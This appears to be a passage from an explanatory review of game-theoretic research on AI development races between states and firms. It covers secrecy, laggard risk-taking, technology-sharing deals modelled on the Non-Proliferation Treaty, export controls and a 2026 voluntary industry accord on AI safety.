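In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu and colleagues relax both assumptions. Luck can let the weaker state win, and in one extension the loser's safety counts too. The more it counts, the more dangerous the race becomes, because the loser is likely to be the less capable state, which tends to invest less in safety, and because each state keeps less of the benefit of its own caution. This extension restores some of the danger from laggards that Armstrong and colleagues' rules exclude.

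In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues study two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to maximise safety. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. If the winner raced, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. When the states are nearly level, the usual danger is that both race, which they call "Preemption". When the gap is larger, the leader can also pause while only the laggard races, which they call "Subversion".

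Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be used to compare a close race with an uneven one. Suppose the contest is winner-takes-all, technological uncertainty is at the lower of their two levels, and a catastrophe is 1.5 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At parity, both states race and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If the leader's advantage is large enough to give it an 88% chance of winning when both pause, the leader pauses and the laggard races, with about a 38% chance of winning. The risk then falls to about 6%. (These figures are calculated from the formulas; Roussel and colleagues don't report them.) The laggard is the reckless state, much as in Stafford and colleagues' game, but the race is still safer than a close one. A major reason is that the laggard gets only one chance, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' example it can try again each round until somebody wins or causes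 a disaster. Roussel and colleagues list the one-shot structure among their model's limitations.

The risk depends on the number of competitors as well as the distance between them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in a UChicago Harris article (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced.

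### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

There is some weak experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a two-player race online. In each round, players chose either "Safe" development, which moved them forward 1 step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff but raised their own risk of losing everything after winning or tying. Unlike Stafford and colleagues' laggard, these players always had a cautious option.

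Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, after Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. The effect of being ahead or behind, measured after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). It also depended on what the player had done in the previous round. The most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent choosing Unsafe in the previous round. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger a rival in order to catch up.

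## What rivals know about each other, and what the model implies for AI policy

In the game of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states see both knowledge levels before every decision. The danger from laggards depends on this shared knowledge, because the laggard gambles when it knows it is behind, and the leader hurries when it knows the laggard will gamble. Real states often hide their progress. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme as examples. They credit the 2021 version of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's paper with the point that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. States can't make that mistake in the 2022 game because each knows its rival's level.

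Stafford and colleagues address secrecy only in their discussion, which offers conjectures rather than results of the model about what would happen if hacking ended secrecy between great powers. In this scenario, states obtain each other's knowledge, not just a clearer view of who is ahead. They suggest that a hostile laggard that drew level this way would take fewer risks, but that a laggard previously too weak to compete might become just capable enough to gamble. A state with a brief lead would also have a reason to use it quickly.

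### When states cannot see each other's capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues make information the main subject of their model, which has a single round:

1. Chance gives each state a research capability x, between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each state chooses a safety level s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so its performance is k = x − s.
3. State 1 wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).
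4. The winner deploys the technology, and its s is the chance that no disaster follows.

The number m measures "decisiveness", or how likely a small lead is to win. Suppose two states are equally capable and one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, and to 65% if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

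Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, states don't even know their own capability. In the second, each knows only its own (private information), and in the third, each knows its own and its rival's (public information).

With public information, the gap between the states determines how much safety they give up. At an exact tie, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(mη), or 1 if that is smaller, where η is enmity. The table has some examples with enmity at 0.9, calculated from the model's formulas:

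| Leader's advantage in capability | Disaster risk, m = 3 | Disaster risk, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |

When capabilities are private, a state can respond only to its own strength. A weak state cuts safety because it probably needs to, while a strong one can be careful. Revealing capabilities leads rivals to take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart, and more if they turn out to be close.

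Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main chart, where μ is 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that don't even know their own capability are never worse off than those with private information, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

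Armstrong and colleagues warned that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm this for very decisive races, but only if capabilities vary enough. In the limit where the better performer always wins, their formulas give a risk of about 49% for both public and private information when μ is 1.44. When μ is twice as large, the risk is about 28% with public information and 15% with private information. Public information is dangerous whenever the two states are close in capability, while private information is dangerous mainly when both are weak, which becomes rare faster as the range of capabilities widens.

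One of Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 instead sped up competition, because it showed the Americans that a close rival had beaten them to a satellite. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues selected one example for each combination of secrecy and closeness.

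Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, but suggest using people's certainty about future progress as a rough sign of it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the race had become more secretive and less careful. They therefore think disclosure is most useful early on, when nobody can be sure that a small lead will matter.

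### Secrecy and promises to slow down

If rivals meet repeatedly, information also lets a state or firm notice a broken promise and respond to it. In an extension of their model of two AI firms, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, L, when the rival deploys its AI model. Both firms are supposed to advance at the speed of safety research, g. A firm that secretly advances at full speed, 1, builds a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival finds out. The rival then starts racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead.

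Firms can't sustain mutual slowing, however short the delay, if the technology isn't dangerous enough, and they can sustain it however long the delay if the technology is very dangerous. At levels of danger in between, they can sustain it only up to some maximum delay. In a calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, raising the rate of danger from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that maximum about seven times as long. The calculation uses the profit and discounting figures from one of their illustrations and assumes a constant rate of danger above the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, track their internal progress.

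This is consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about openness, because in their single-round model a state can use what it learns only to decide how much safety to give up. It can't make its restraint conditional on its rival's.

### What Stafford, Trager and Dafoe recommend

In the 2022 model, reducing enmity is the only measure that never raises the minimum risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest institutions that build trust. But the benefit of reducing enmity can be very uneven. In the earlier example of the gambling laggard, most of it comes at the single point where the laggard stops gambling. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that losing can be very damaging simply because the technology makes the winner so much stronger. A believable promise to share the technology's benefits might then reduce enmity even if the two governments still distrusted each other.

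The model also gives outsiders a reason to change the gap between two rivals. If a hostile laggard is willing to gamble, other countries could help it catch up so that it can compete more safely, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too generally, because even third parties may do better to reduce enmity or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying. They see the result as mainly useful for identifying dangerous moments. Changing the gap can also backfire, since too little help could make a laggard that had no hope of winning capable enough to compete but still frustrated.

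Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better for researchers to delay sharing a partial safety advance until the technology has become much safer. This applies only if rivals are holding back and the advance would tempt them to stop holding back. If rivals were already deploying fully, delay would only prolong the danger. Stafford and colleagues also say that sharing safety research isn't always harmful, and that it may well help when enmity is high.

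They also propose directing some safety research at less powerful versions, so that states choose those instead. In the earlier example, making the weaker version safer restored mutual restraint. But this can backfire if both states would otherwise have waited for the safe technology, as the earlier pair of tied states with enmity at 0.18 can. If researchers lower the weaker version's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 4%, each of these states gains by deploying it first, so waiting is no longer an equilibrium and the lowest achievable risk rises to about 7%.

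### Technology in return for restraint

All of this advice assumes that the rivals can't make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A leader shares some of its technology, and in return a laggard stops pursuing the most powerful kind.

In their game, research produces a series of "basic" AI discoveries, any of which might turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

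Sharing technology makes the deal credible because it keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always resume the race. Suppose the leader paid the laggard money instead. The leader would keep advancing while the laggard stood still, and eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten a race. The leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before the payments ended. The leader can foresee that too and would stop even earlier, and so on back to the start. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

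Payments are most likely to unravel when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. In some other cases only payments work, so neither method is always better.

When basic discoveries are valuable and the stakes are high, a deal to share technology may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one, the laggard prefers to race for the breakthrough, and at three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. High stakes can also help make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader doesn't fear a race enough to share at any gap.

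The deal can sometimes hold even when a side could cheat unseen. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but this costs money and an accident would expose it. If the breakthrough is far enough away, the laggard is better off not cheating. In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two sides agree on a fixed schedule for sharing. That deal may still collapse if the leader happens to have nothing new to share when a transfer is due.

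The real treaty fits this account only partly. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft banning the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to permanent inequality, and the final 1968 text included a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology for them. Stafford and Trager read this as a bargain with states that were close enough to be a threat. They note that the historian Swango disagrees, partly because the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries outside the treaty. Evidence on the treaty's effects is also mixed. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, but one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

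### American and Chinese AI

The 2022 paper appeared just after the United States tightened restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China and began subsidising chip production at home. China was investing heavily in its own chips. Stafford and colleagues ask how these policies will affect global security. Under their model, export controls may make the race safer if they keep a laggard too weak to gamble, but more dangerous if they leave it capable with little hope of catching up, especially if the controls also increase hostility. The model can't represent one side learning more slowly than the other, because both states have the same α.

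Export controls also matter for the kind of deal in *The IAEA Solution*, because Stafford and Trager count not imposing controls as a way of sharing technology. A government could therefore offer to relax some controls in return for a rival's restraint, but it would first have to find technology that helps the rival without bringing it much closer to the dangerous technology.

Comparing the best American and Chinese models doesn't settle which of these situations applies. Tests of released models measure how powerful they are, while a knowledge level in the 2022 game also includes how well a state understands the dangers. Developers may also have more powerful models that they haven't released. Even a good estimate of the gap would leave out enmity, which nobody can observe directly and which governments have reasons to exaggerate or deny.

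### Proposals to slow down, and the White House accord

The racers in the current debate are often firms. In September 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mostly protect the firms that already lead.

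These proposals concern the speed of development, which the 2022 model holds fixed. The model is therefore more informative about when firms should release a finished system than about whether they should slow their research.

Separately, on September 29, President Trump hosted representatives of the major AI companies and published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

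According to the economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

In the 2022 model's terms, the accord might lower δ0 or δ1, the chances that a deployment causes a disaster, but it does little about enmity or the reward for winning. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may not get the view of each other's progress that Fudenberg and Koh consider useful for mutual slowing.

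Gan models the accord's effect on three competing labs, each of which decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, a figure from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 54%. The labs would offset part of this gain by racing faster, raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. If they also had to obey a common limit on research speed, the chance would be 4%. If only one lab slowed down, the others would slow down too, but by less. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and his model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

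Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead. His conclusion is more favorable to openness than Stafford and colleagues' discussion, largely because all the labs would then share one frontier, so no weaker competitor would deploy a riskier version of its own. He adds that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

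A government can impose a common rule on the firms in its jurisdiction, but no comparable authority can impose one on the United States and China. An agreement among American firms to go slower might therefore reduce the pressure they put on each other without much changing the race between the two countries. Fudenberg and Koh model competition between firms, but they think their results might also apply to that race.
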